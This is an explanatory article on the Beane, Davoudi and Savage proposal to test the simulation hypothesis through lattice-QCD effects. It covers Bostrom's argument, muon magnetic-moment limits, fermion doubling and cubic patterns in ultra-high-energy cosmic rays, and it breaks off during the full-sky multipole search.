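# Testing the simulation hypothesis with lattice QCD: the proposal of Beane, Davoudi and Savage

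## Bostrom's argument, lattice QCD and the 2012 proposal

In October 2012 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage posted a preprint about the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our universe is a computer simulation. They assumed that the simulators replace continuous space and time with a cubic lattice, a regular grid of points, much as physicists do today when they compute the strong nuclear force. They proposed looking for a cubic pattern in the directions from which the highest-energy cosmic rays (fast particles from space) reach the Earth.

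The European Physical Journal A published the work in September 2014 as *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2014). In the 2012 abstract, the authors specified a cubic lattice and the "unimproved" Wilson action, the simplest common rule for putting particles such as electrons and quarks on a lattice. They dropped both details from the 2014 abstract and kept the rest almost word for word.

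The idea of a universe that computes is older than Bostrom's argument. EARTH Magazine's *Giving Konrad Zuse his due* recounts that Zuse, a computer pioneer, surmised in *Calculating Space* (1969) that the universe might be one enormous finite state machine, a device that steps from one definite state to the next by fixed rules. Edward Fredkin later developed a similar picture of physics as a grid of cells that update by a local rule. In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, the cosmologist John Barrow expected a simulation to show occasional glitches and small drifts in the constants of nature. Beane, Davoudi and Savage asked a narrower question, namely how the known errors of one existing simulation method would look from inside the simulation.

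### Bostrom's simulation argument

Their reason for taking the hypothesis seriously at all came from philosophy. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. The human species is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physical law allows.
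2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

This is the simulation argument, which differs from the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our world is a simulation. Someone can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, but must then believe that civilisations like ours nearly always die out early or hardly ever simulate their past.

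Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, say synapse by synapse. His argument also requires abundant computing power. He estimates that simulating a human brain would take 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and simulating the mental history of all humankind 10^33 to 10^36 operations in total. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate that history in a millionth of a second or less. Bostrom calls such a run an ancestor simulation. It would include the surroundings only in as much detail as the simulated people would notice.

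The rest is counting. Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that take an interest in running ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then, on average, f_p × f_I × N_I simulated ones. If real and simulated histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

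f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N_I) / (f_p × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives to the posthuman stage (f_p = 0.01), that one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in simulating its past (f_I = 0.01), and that each of those runs a million simulations. Then f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%, because 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. Almost everybody lives in a simulation even though survival and interest are both rare. For f_sim to be below one half, f_p × f_I would have to be below one in a million. A million simulations is a low figure by Bostrom's estimates, since a single planet-sized computer could run that many in a second. So either f_p is close to zero, or f_I is, or f_sim is close to one.

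*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) points out that the condition about equal populations matters, because the original formula goes wrong if the civilisations that run no simulations are much more populous than the ones that do. Suppose 99 billion people live in one civilisation, which runs no simulations, and 1 billion live in another before it runs a single simulation of its past. The formula puts the fraction of people who are simulated at 0.5/1.5, or a third, but the true fraction is 1 billion out of 101 billion, about 1%.

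They offered two repairs. One is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. They worked through factors of up to a million, and the three-way conclusion still held. The other is to count only people at our own point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest in time to the first 1 MHz processor. Each history can contain at most one such person, however large its population.

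All this yields a headcount, and Bostrom needs a further step to turn it into a belief about ourselves. Suppose we know that a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and have no other evidence about which group we belong to. Then, by what he calls a bland indifference principle, our credence that we are in a simulation should equal x:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom's analogy is a stretch of "junk" DNA that x% of people carry, with no visible effect. Anyone who has not had a gene test should put their chance of carrying it at x%, no matter how much carriers and non-carriers differ in their thoughts and experiences. The principle applies only until there is a test result, and Beane, Davoudi and Savage were in effect proposing a test of whether we live in a simulation.

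### How lattice QCD works

Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is the theory of quarks and of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force between them. Nobody can solve its equations with pen and paper at the energies of ordinary matter. The usual method starts from free particles and adds corrections for the force between them, but at those energies the force is too strong for the corrections to be small.

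Computers face a different obstacle, which is that they cannot store infinitely many numbers. In a quantum field theory, every kind of particle has a field with a value at each point of space and each moment of time, and even a tiny volume contains infinitely many points. Kenneth Wilson solved this problem in 1974 by putting the theory on a grid. *Introduction to Lattice Field Theory* (Briceño, 2025) explains that he took the idea from the physics of solids, where there is a real distance between neighbouring atoms. In Wilson's version the distance between neighbouring points, the lattice spacing b, is artificial, and the grid runs through time as well as space. The quark fields sit on the points. The gluon field sits on the links between neighbouring points, as a 3 × 3 matrix that relates the quarks' "colour" (the strong-force counterpart of electric charge) at one end to their colour at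 the other. The grid must also be finite, so the calculation takes place in a box of width L.

Quantum mechanics adds a complication, because a field has no single history. The theory gives every possible configuration of the field a weight, and any measurable quantity is a weighted average over all of them. There are far too many to go through, so physicists sample. A Monte Carlo program, one that works with random numbers, produces a long chain of configurations in which the heavily weighted ones turn up more often. The physicists then evaluate some quantity O on each, and take the plain average:

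⟨O⟩ ≈ (1/N) × [O(U_1) + O(U_2) + … + O(U_N)]

U_1 to U_N are the sampled configurations. O might be the correlation between the field at one time and at a later time, and the rate at which that correlation decays gives the mass of a particle such as the proton. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (Aarts, Bali and colleagues, 2026) notes that one configuration by itself has no direct physical meaning. The statistical error shrinks as the sample grows.

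With ordinary time, the weights are oscillating complex numbers, which cannot serve as probabilities. Physicists therefore replace the time t with an imaginary quantity, −iτ, which turns the weights into real, decaying exponentials. As a result, each configuration in a lattice QCD run is a whole block of space and imaginary time, and the run does not show quarks moving about as time passes.

No single lattice spacing b gives the physical answer, so research groups repeat the calculation at several values of b and extrapolate to b = 0, the continuum limit. Different groups use different rules for putting quarks on the lattice, and their results can differ at any given spacing but converge in the limit. Researchers therefore treat the grid as a source of error to remove. Beane, Davoudi and Savage asked what would follow if the universe were itself a simulation on a grid with nonzero spacing.

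A femtometre, or fermi (fm), is 10^-15 m, and a proton is a little under 2 fm across. Present calculations use lattice spacings of about 0.04 to 0.1 fm, according to Aarts and colleagues, in boxes several fm wide. A typical grid has 96 points along each side and 192 in the time direction, about 170 million in all. Savage was a professor at the University of Washington, and Davoudi a graduate student there, when the university announced the proposal. In the announcement, Savage put the simulated region at about 10^-14 m, slightly more than the width of an atomic nucleus.

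### What a grid does to energy and direction

Physicists often quote the spacing as an energy, because in quantum mechanics short distances go with high energies. The conversion is

1/b (in GeV) = 0.197 GeV fm / b (in fm)

where a GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy locked up in the mass of a proton. A spacing of 0.1 fm corresponds to about 2 GeV and a spacing of 0.04 fm to about 5 GeV, so a larger 1/b means a finer lattice. This energy is also, roughly, the most that a particle on the lattice can have. A particle is a wave, a higher energy means a shorter wavelength, and a grid cannot represent a wavelength shorter than two spacings: on the points themselves, such a wave has exactly the same values as some longer one.

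The grid also breaks Lorentz symmetry, the rule in special relativity that the laws of physics are the same in every direction and for every steadily moving observer. Only the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself leave a cubic lattice unchanged. The lattice also has a state of rest, so an observer could in principle tell whether they were moving relative to it. These effects are very slight for particles with energies far below 1/b, because their wavelengths span a great many grid points. Close to 1/b the effects are large, and a particle moving along an edge of the cubes behaves quite differently from one moving along a diagonal. Cosmic rays are relevant because they include the most energetic particles anyone has observed.

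### From a nucleus to a person

The case that a universe might run this way is an extrapolation from the authors' own trade. Beane, Davoudi and Savage regarded lattice QCD as the infancy of a science of universe simulation. Physicists had gone from nothing to small nuclei in a few decades, and given the computers they would presumably go on to molecules, cells and people. As a measure of the effort they took the rough rule that the cost of a calculation grows as

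cost ∝ L^5 / b^6

Most of this scaling comes from the number of points in a four-dimensional grid, (L/b)^4. Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD*, attribute a further factor of L/b to the sampling program, which proposes new configurations and accepts or rejects them. The program needs more and smaller steps on a larger grid to keep its acceptance rate up. The remaining factor of 1/b allows for the longer chains that a fine grid requires, because each configuration resembles the previous one more closely on such a grid.

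Halving b therefore requires 2^6 = 64 times as much computation, and doubling L requires 32 times as much. Enlarging the box from 5 fm to a micrometre, about the size of a small bacterium, multiplies L by 2 × 10^8, which at fixed b increases the computation by a factor of about 3 × 10^41.

To estimate when factors of that size might come within reach, Beane, Davoudi and Savage looked at two programmes that produce lattice configurations for other physicists to use. They had about twelve years of data from the MILC collaboration and about five from the Spectrum collaboration. For each, they plotted the logarithm of L^5/b^6 against the year and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. If the trend continues, simulations reach the volume of a large molecule in less than a century and that of a human body "soon" afterwards. But at a steady exponential pace, the step from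 molecule to body would take longer than all the growth before it. The computation required increases by a factor of about 3 × 10^31 from 5 fm to a molecule of ten nanometres, and by another factor of 10^40 from that molecule to a body a metre across.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage called their own extrapolation wild and said how it could fail. Computing power might stop doubling every couple of years, as Moore's law describes. A technological singularity could change the trend unpredictably, and human extinction would end it. The extrapolation also covers only the computation needed to produce configurations, and the computation needed to work out the behaviour of a cell from them might grow faster. On the other hand, simulators could greatly reduce the computation by using coarser descriptions wherever the fine detail makes no difference, as engineers do with fluids. In 2012 there was also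 no working method for putting the weak nuclear force on a lattice, since that force is chiral (it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently), and no quantum theory of gravity to simulate. The three assumed that somebody would supply both.

The record since then is mixed. The field's computing has roughly followed Moore's law for most of the time since the 1980s, according to a European survey of the physics for a future collider, *ECFA Higgs, electroweak, and top Factory Study* (2025). But the boxes are still only several fm wide, and fine grids have proved harder than the rule L^5/b^6 implies. The rule allows only one power of 1/b for the lengthening of the chains, but *Parallel Tempered Metadynamics* (2025) reports either a power of about 5 or 6 or exponential growth. The ECFA survey describes the same slowdown as a limit on work at grid spacings well below 0.04 fm. Some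 forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Abbott and colleagues recall that around 2001, scaling rules of this type implied that calculations with realistic quark masses would stay out of reach of any computer then in prospect. Physicists nicknamed this barrier the Berlin wall, and better algorithms soon got past it. Abbott and colleagues conclude that such rules hold only over limited ranges, and the extrapolation here spans forty powers of ten.

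The factor of 3 × 10^41 for a bacterium is calculated with the lattice spacing b at today's value of about 0.1 fm, or 2 GeV in energy terms. Beane, Davoudi and Savage use cosmic rays to derive a limit of about 10^11 GeV for our universe, which means a spacing of about 10^-12 fm or less. Under their scaling rule, shrinking b to that value multiplies the computation required by 10^66, even if the box stays the same size. On an exponential trend, that increase would take about 220 more doublings of computing power. This does not rule out a lattice simulation of anything like our world, but it puts one much further off than the trend lines indicate.

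They also suggested a motive for the simulators. String theory, a candidate for a unified theory of all the forces, seems to allow roughly 10^500 possible universes with different particle masses and constants, known as the string landscape. Physicists cannot calculate which of these ours should be. Future scientists might explore the landscape by simulating universes and observing the results. This differs from Bostrom's scenario, in which descendants recreate their ancestors. The simulators would set the laws and constants and let the program run, without scripting the inhabitants or interfering with them. "If you make the simulations big enough, something like our universe should emerge," Savage said in the University of Washington's announcement.

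Simulators with finite resources cannot set the lattice spacing b to zero, so some trace of it must remain, and in principle the inhabitants could find it by experiment. Three questions are in dispute: whether anybody who simulated a universe would run it on such a lattice, with the Wilson action or some better rule; what the measurements show, especially those of cosmic rays; and what a cubic pattern in the sky, or the lack of one, would imply for Bostrom's argument, which is about simulated people and does not involve a lattice.

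## Would a simulated universe run on such a lattice?

To get numbers out of the idea, Beane, Davoudi and Savage had to fix how the simulators work. They made four assumptions:

- The computer is a classical one, although the universe that it simulates is quantum.
- Space and time form a rigid grid of four-dimensional cubes, with the same spacing b everywhere.
- The simulation is an early one, so the simulators use the cheapest rule for matter particles, the Wilson action without improvement.
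- Somebody will find the missing methods for simulating the weak nuclear force and gravity.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage expected a lattice because nobody knows another way to define QCD as a consistent theory, so the lattice may be more than a primitive numerical tool. A uniform grid is harder to defend. If the simulators saved computation by using coarser descriptions, as they also expected, the mesh might be fine inside atoms and coarse in empty space, and the inhabitants would have no single lattice spacing b to measure.

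### What the Wilson action does to a magnetic moment

A lattice theory replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring points. For a wave of momentum p on a grid of spacing b, the simplest difference gives sin(bp)/b where the continuous theory has p, in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. The two agree closely for long waves, but the sine falls back to zero at p = π/b, the momentum of the shortest wave the grid can hold. A wave that should have very high energy therefore behaves like a particle at rest. Each of the four components of momentum can be near 0 or near π/b, so one kind of particle becomes sixteen. Physicists call the fifteen unwanted copies doublers.

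Wilson removed the doublers by adding a term (1 − cos bp)/b for each direction. At p = π/b this term equals 2/b, which acts as a mass and makes the doublers too heavy to affect low-energy physics. At momenta well below 1/b the term is about bp²/2, which leaves a small error proportional to b.

The error shows up in magnetism. An electron is a small magnet whose strength is g × (e/2m) times its spin, where e is its charge and m its mass. The simplest relativistic theory gives g = 2, and quantum corrections raise it by about 0.1%. For a charged particle, Wilson's extra term contributes an additional magnetic moment of about e × b times the spin, whatever the particle's mass. The ordinary moment shrinks as the mass grows, so the relative effect is larger for heavier particles:

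g(b)/2 = g(0)/2 + C_p × m × b

C_p is a number close to 1 for the unimproved action. This makes the muon, which is 207 times as heavy as the electron, the better probe. The prediction for the muon depends on the fine-structure constant α, the strength of electromagnetism, and physicists took its value from the electron's g, which the lattice also shifts. Allowing for this subtracts the electron's share:

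difference in g/2 = (m_μ − m_e) × b

In 2012 the measured g/2 of the muon was 1.00116592089 and the predicted value was 1.00116591802. The difference, 2.87 × 10^-9, was 3.6 times its uncertainty. Dividing it by the mass difference of 0.105 GeV gives b ≈ 2.7 × 10^-8 per GeV, and Beane, Davoudi and Savage quoted 1/b = (3.6 ± 1.1) × 10^7 GeV. They treated this as a rough limit on the spacing, not a discovery. The shift has no preferred direction in space, so many other kinds of new physics could have produced it.

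The discrepancy has since gone away. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the final result of the Fermilab experiment, which corresponds to g/2 = 1.001165920705 with an uncertainty of 1.5 × 10^-10. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) gives a prediction of 1.00116592033, with an uncertainty of 6.2 × 10^-10. Nearly all of the change since 2012 is in the prediction. Aliberti and colleagues used lattice QCD for the largest contribution from quarks and gluons because the collision data behind the older estimates had become inconsistent.

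The limits below are new calculations that put the 2025 values into the 2012 formula, not published results. The difference in g/2 is (3.8 ± 6.4) × 10^-10, so b = (3.6 ± 6.1) × 10^-9 per GeV, which is consistent with zero. The top of that range puts 1/b above about 10^8 GeV, or above 6 × 10^7 GeV allowing two standard errors. The spacing suggested by the 2012 discrepancy would shift g/2 by almost four standard errors more than the 2025 figures show. The precision of the theoretical prediction now limits the test. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, say that the prediction must improve by a factor of four to make full use of the measurement. If it did, and the prediction and measurement agreed, the lower limit on 1/b would rise to about 5 × 10^8 GeV.

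A second estimate from 2012 used two measurements of the fine-structure constant α. The electron's g-factor gave 1/α = 137.035999084, while an experiment on the recoil of rubidium atoms gave 137.035999049. A lattice with spacing b would shift the first value of α by 2π × m_e × b and barely change the second. The two values differed by (1.9 ± 5.5) × 10^-12, which is consistent with no shift and requires 1/b to be above about 4 × 10^8 GeV.

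Neither comparison could reveal a cubic pattern. In the Wilson action, effects that depend on direction first appear at order b², and in a hydrogen atom they move the energy levels by about

δE ~ α⁴ × m_e³ × b²

For 1/b = 10^8 GeV, this is of order 10^-26 eV, which is too small for anyone to measure. Ionizing the atom, by comparison, takes 13.6 eV. Beane, Davoudi and Savage also warned that their limits were only estimates, because they had treated electromagnetism without the weak force.

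### Improved lattices

Competent simulators would probably remove the magnetic error. In 1985, Bahman Sheikholeslami and Rainer Wohlert showed that adding a term of the same form with the opposite sign cancels it. The Spectrum collaboration, one of the two programmes behind the 2012 extrapolation of computing requirements, already used that term. Simulators could also use a lattice that preserves chiral symmetry, which means that its equations keep massless left-handed and right-handed particles separate. The magnetic term turns left-handed particles into right-handed ones and vice versa, so the symmetry forbids it and C_p becomes zero or exponentially small.

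Beane, Davoudi and Savage conceded most of this. They saw no reason why the simulators must have made the improvement, but thought it unlikely that any except the very earliest universe simulations would lack it. Even the earliest may include it, because physicists adopted improvement when their simulated boxes were only a few femtometres wide, and simulators who followed a similar path would reach a box large enough to contain galaxies very late.

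Improvement removes nearly all of the muon test's power. If the leading shift in g/2 were about (m_μ × b)² instead of m_μ × b, the 2025 limit would drop from 10^8 GeV to roughly 3,000 GeV. Improvement of this kind does not eliminate the maximum energy that a grid imposes, so the 2012 proposal relies mainly on cosmic rays.

### Fermion doubling and the weak force

The physicist David Tong has raised the more basic difficulty that our laws of physics may not fit on any lattice. In *Are we Living in the Matrix?* (2021), he dismisses the simulation hypothesis as a daft question but is interested in the related question of whether a computer can simulate the known laws of physics. He cites a theorem by Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya which implies that it cannot. As *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) states the theorem, a lattice with exact chiral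 symmetry must contain doublers if its equations are local, the same at every point, and hermitian (a mathematical condition that keeps energies real).

Wilson's remedy gives the doublers a mass by coupling the left-handed part of each particle to the right-handed part. This is compatible with electromagnetism and the strong force, which act on both parts alike. But the weak force acts only on the left-handed part, so the coupling would break the gauge symmetry that the theory of the weak force depends on.

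Tong told The Independent that anyone who wants to engage with the hypothesis properly has to deal with this problem, and that nobody mentions it. Beane, Davoudi and Savage did mention it in 2012, but they only assumed that a solution would be found.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Tong in a blog post, *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, pointing out that Tong himself admits the refutation is clickbait for a lecture on doubling. Physicists have long had ways around the problem, even if they could not prove that any of them always works. One is to add a dimension of space, with the left-handed particles on one boundary and their unwanted partners on another, far away.

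Aaronson also separates three questions: whether known methods can simulate known physics, whether any computer could simulate any physical process, and whether somebody outside our universe is simulating it. He thinks the answer to one implies nothing significant about the others. If lattice methods could not simulate known physics, another method might. If our physics were beyond every computer we can conceive of, the simulators might have better ones. And if our physics were computable, it would not follow that anyone was simulating it.

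This is a good defence of the simulation hypothesis, but it does little to support the 2012 proposal by Beane, Davoudi and Savage, which works only if the simulators use a lattice. If the weak force could not be put on a lattice and the simulators used some other method, there would be no cubic pattern to look for.

In January 2026, *Exactly Solvable 1+1d Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories* gave exact lattice versions of some chiral theories, but only in one dimension of space and for simpler forces that resemble electromagnetism. In October 2026, Craig constructed a lattice version of the whole Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*.

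Craig starts from "overlap" fermions, which avoid the theorem by slightly changing the definition of handedness. The altered symmetry is exact on the lattice and becomes the ordinary one as b shrinks. But which waves count as left-handed now depends on the force fields around them, and this leaves the phase (an angle) of each field configuration's contribution undetermined. These phases must be chosen consistently without breaking the symmetry behind the forces. Martin Lüscher had managed this for electromagnetism-like forces. Craig did it for the Standard Model by comparing the lattice with a series of ever finer ones and adding up the differences. The sum converges because the charges of the quarks and leptons in each generation cancel in the right combination. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra led the work on the proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified.

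Two variants avoid lattice fermions. Hsu (2026), in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions*, and Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, put only the force fields on the grid (and, in Hsu's version, the Higgs field). They fill in the field values smoothly between grid points and let the matter particles move in continuous space, so doubling never arises. Witten shows that a computer could in principle carry out the calculation.

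Nobody can run any of this yet. Witten rules out a straightforward Monte Carlo calculation because the weights of the configurations are not positive. Craig says the construction works in principle rather than in practice, and nobody has shown that the theory has a proper limit as the lattice spacing b goes to zero. Gravity is still missing. Even so, the assumption that somebody would find a way to put the weak force on a lattice looks much more plausible than it did in 2012.

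The same work weakens the muon and fine-structure limits, because their assumption of unimproved Wilson fermions fits poorly with a working weak force. Craig's lattice has an exact chiral symmetry, and the matter particles in the other two constructions are not on a lattice. A simulation of our universe has to include the weak force, so it cannot use the plain Wilson action for everything, and the magnetic term proportional to b should be absent.

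### Many configurations, no history

A commenter called Moshe raised the objection, under Aaronson's post, that even a perfect lattice calculation may not be something anyone could live in. Physicists extract the physical answer as a small signal from many configurations, so no single run is a copy of physical events.

Aaronson replied that people disagree about what kind of simulation would be enough to bring something into existence. He wrote that if God has to estimate our world by Monte Carlo sampling, we can't rule out that this is just an implementation detail. Moshe accepted that one could extend the hypothesis this way, but said people would then exist as a faint signal in the post-processing and not in the simulation itself.

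Imaginary time makes the difficulty worse than the exchange suggests. Bostrom's simulated people are conscious because the computer replicates the processes of a brain, and a process is a sequence of states in which earlier ones cause later ones. A block of space and imaginary time contains no such sequence, and the order in which the program generates the blocks is unrelated to the order of events in the simulated world. Attributing consciousness to the simulation on the grounds that the averages contain all the facts about a brain would require a more permissive view of consciousness than the one Bostrom started from.

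The simulators could instead work in real time, using a "Hamiltonian" lattice, which has a grid in space only and a quantum state that evolves from moment to moment. Beane, Davoudi and Savage mention this option in a footnote and call it possible but too computationally demanding at present. A grid of 300 points with a single two-valued quantity at each has 2^300 possible arrangements, and a classical computer would need a number for each arrangement to represent a general quantum state. That is about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The 2012 extrapolation from nuclei to people does not cover these computing demands, since it was based on past imaginary-time calculations.

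A quantum computer would need only 300 quantum bits for the same state, so real-time simulators would presumably use one. *Lattice Hamiltonians for Chiral Gauge Theories* (Grabowska, 2026) offers a real-time lattice for theories like that of the weak force as a starting point for quantum circuits, but leaves a full treatment of changing force fields for later. Using a quantum computer would not by itself undermine the 2012 proposal, since it can also run a cubic grid, but moving to real time creates a different problem.

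### One top speed for every particle

In special relativity, all particles have the same top speed, the speed of light. A lattice in real time does not guarantee this. Each kind of particle i could have its own top speed c_i, with

E² = p² × c_i² + m² × c_i⁴

John Collins, Alejandro Perez and colleagues argued in 2004 that making the grid finer does not, in general, remove the differences in particles' top speeds. A quantum particle continually emits and reabsorbs other particles with momenta up to 1/b, where the effects of the grid are large. This changes the particle's top speed by an amount that depends on how strongly it interacts and hardly at all on b. Because different particles interact differently, they end up with different top speeds.

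For electromagnetism, a reasonable guess is a change of one part in a thousand. Observations limit the differences to about one part in 10^21 or 10^22, according to figures Beane, Davoudi and Savage cite from Sidney Coleman and Sheldon Glashow. The simulators would therefore have to adjust the equations for each kind of particle so that the changes cancelled to about eighteen digits.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage replied that this is no more of a problem for a simulated universe than for lattice QCD, because quantum corrections preserve whatever symmetries the lattice equations have. They are right about lattice QCD. Its grid runs through imaginary time, which enters the equations in the same way as a direction in space, so rotating the time axis into a space axis leaves the equations unchanged. If a particle's top speed differed from that of light, time and space would enter the equations differently,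 so the symmetry rules this out for every particle.

However, the protection depends on that symmetry, which their footnote attributes to imaginary time. In a Hamiltonian lattice, time is not a direction of the grid. Cubic symmetry still makes a particle's top speed the same along the three axes of space, but it does not determine that speed. Witten notes a similar problem for irregular lattices in imaginary time, which need extra tuning to stop quantum corrections from favouring some directions. The Spectrum collaboration encountered this problem in practice because its grids are finer in time than in space. Its physicists had to tune the equations for quarks and gluons to restore the relation between energy and momentum that relativity requires.

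In reply to a reader's question about time dilation, Aaronson says that a simulation can run in a single reference frame, since it need not use every symmetry of the theory. This works well for light on its own, where the errors shrink with the lattice spacing b, but it is not enough for interacting quantum particles on a real-time lattice. He also says that physicists would have noticed "pixels" in spacetime long ago. That seems correct for a real-time lattice without tuning, however small the spacing. An imaginary-time lattice could still have escaped notice, because its violations of relativity shrink as b².

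So the version of the proposal that best explains why we see no lattice is also the one in which it is hardest to say that anything happens. Simulators who wanted a real sequence of events could still do the tuning by hand, producing an eighteen-digit coincidence that would need an explanation in a fundamental theory. But they would have to do this for every kind of particle, which is hard to reconcile with an early simulation that uses the available rule that needs the least computation.

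## The cosmic-ray test and what the sky shows

The cosmic-ray test relies on the highest energy that a grid allows. Beane, Davoudi and Savage worked out that maximum from the lattice dispersion relation, the formula that gives a particle's energy E from its momentum k. In special relativity a massless particle obeys E² = k_x² + k_y² + k_z², in units where the speed of light is 1. For a massless boson, such as a photon, on a cubic lattice with spacing b, the formula becomes

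sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk_x/2) + sin²(bk_y/2) + sin²(bk_z/2)

The hyperbolic sine (sinh) on the left comes from the grid in time, because switching from imaginary to ordinary time turns a sine into a hyperbolic sine. At low energies sin x and sinh x are both close to x, so the equation reduces to the relativistic formula. At high energies the two sides behave differently, because sinh can grow without limit but no term on the right can exceed 1.

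If the momentum points along an edge of the cubes, only one term on the right is nonzero. Then sinh(bE/2) is at most 1, which means that E is at most 1.76/b. Diagonal directions allow two or three nonzero terms, and so more energy:

| Direction of the momentum | Highest energy, massless boson | Highest energy, massless Wilson fermion |
|---|---|---|
| Along an edge | 1.76/b | 1.10/b |
| Along the diagonal of a face | 2.29/b | 1.61/b |
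| Along the diagonal of the cube | 2.63/b | 1.95/b |

The last column comes from the longer formula for matter particles under the Wilson action, which Beane, Davoudi and Savage also applied to protons. Either way, the most energetic particles have momenta along the diagonals of the cube. Some press reports wrongly said the momenta were along its axes. A cube has four diagonals, so the favoured directions form eight points on the sky, arranged like the corners of a cube.

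Cosmic rays that reach us from other galaxies would spread out around the favoured directions instead of forming eight bright spots, and their energies would be somewhat below the cap. This is because a particle slows down close to the cap, where its energy hardly rises with momentum, and would stand still exactly at the cap. Its direction of travel can also differ from the direction of its momentum.

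### The GZK cut-off and the limit on b

Ordinary physics also removes the most energetic cosmic rays. In 1966 Kenneth Greisen, and independently Georgiy Zatsepin and Vadim Kuzmin, realised that fast protons must collide with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A proton with momentum p that meets a photon head-on can turn into a heavier particle, the Δ, if the photon's energy ω is at least

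ω = (m_Δ² − m_N²) / (4p)

The Δ soon decays into a pion and a proton or neutron with less energy than the original proton. With m_Δ = 1.232 GeV and m_N = 0.938 GeV, the numerator is 0.64 GeV². An average background photon has about 6 × 10^-4 eV, enough to affect protons of about 2.5 × 10^20 eV. Photons with five times the average energy are rarer, but still common enough to slow protons from about 5 × 10^19 eV upwards. This is the GZK cut-off, and observatories see the flux of cosmic rays fall steeply near that energy.

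Particles with energies of around 10^20 eV, or 10^11 GeV, still arrive, and this limits the lattice spacing b. They could not exist if the lattice capped particle energies far below that level. Beane, Davoudi and Savage took the cap to be roughly 1/b, so 1/b must be at least about 10^11 GeV and b at most about 10^-12 fm. Their preprint puts the GZK cut-off at about 6 × 10^20 eV, ten times the usual value. This looks like a slip, but it matters little because their limit corresponds to 10^20 eV, which is closer to the usual value.

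Single events give a similar limit. *Source models of ultrahigh-energy cosmic rays* (2026) lists the two most energetic on record as a 320 EeV event that the Fly's Eye detector recorded in 1991 and the more recent 240 EeV "Amaterasu" particle (1 EeV is 10^18 eV, or 10^9 GeV). If the first was a proton, and if protons obey the formula for Wilson fermions, then its energy, 3.2 × 10^11 GeV, must be less than 1.95/b, so 1/b must be above 1.6 × 10^11 GeV.

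A somewhat finer lattice would be almost invisible, because the GZK process would slow protons down before their energies came anywhere near the cap. The lattice would then act only through a small change in the photon energy needed to make a Δ. Beane, Davoudi and Savage calculated this change for a lattice at rest relative to the background radiation. Their result, rewritten in terms of the direction of travel (n_x, n_y, n_z), is approximately

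ω = (m_Δ² − m_N²)/(4p) × [1 + 0.42 (bp)² (n_x⁴ + n_y⁴ + n_z⁴ − 3/5)]

The sum of fourth powers is 1 along an axis and 1/3 along a diagonal of the cube, so the threshold varies across the sky by 0.28 (bp)². At bp = 0.1, which means a lattice ten times finer than the limit for protons of 10^20 eV, the variation is about 0.3%. The pattern is also the reverse of the one the cap produces. Protons moving along the axes need slightly more energetic photons, which are rarer, so slightly more of these protons survive.

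Even if the scarcity of energetic photons magnified a 0.3% effect tenfold, to 3%, present data could not show it. The Pierre Auger Collaboration's *Large-scale cosmic ray anisotropies with 19 years of data* (2024) puts the strength of the dipole above 32 EeV at 17%, with an uncertainty of 4 to 5 percentage points. The test therefore works only if 1/b is close to 10^11 GeV. Many physicists expect any graininess of space to appear near the Planck energy, about 10^19 GeV, and a lattice that fine would leave no trace in cosmic rays.

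### What a cubic pattern would look like

Astronomers describe a pattern on the sky as a sum of multipoles, labelled by ℓ. A pattern with cubic symmetry cannot contain a dipole (ℓ=1), which has one strong side and one weak side, because opposite directions in a cube are equivalent. This also rules out ℓ=3. A quadrupole (ℓ=2) would stretch the pattern along some axes at the expense of others, so it is ruled out because the cube's three axes are equivalent. The lowest multipole that can vary over the sky and still look the same after every rotation that maps the cube onto itself is ℓ=4, in the combination n_x⁴ + n_y⁴ + n_z⁴ − 3/5 from the formula above.

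Searching for it requires a view of the whole sky, which no single ground-based observatory has. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina covers 85% of the sky, and the smaller Telescope Array in Utah covers the far north. In *New full-sky studies of the distribution of ultra-high-energy cosmic-ray arrival directions*, Gálvez Ureña, Anchordoqui and colleagues (2025) combined Auger data from 2004 to 2022 with Telescope Array data from 2008 to 2024. The observatories' energy scales differ, so the team matched them using the band of sky that both observe. Their sample for the multipole search has 2,936 events from Auger and 513 from the Telescope Array above 32 EeV on Auger's scale.

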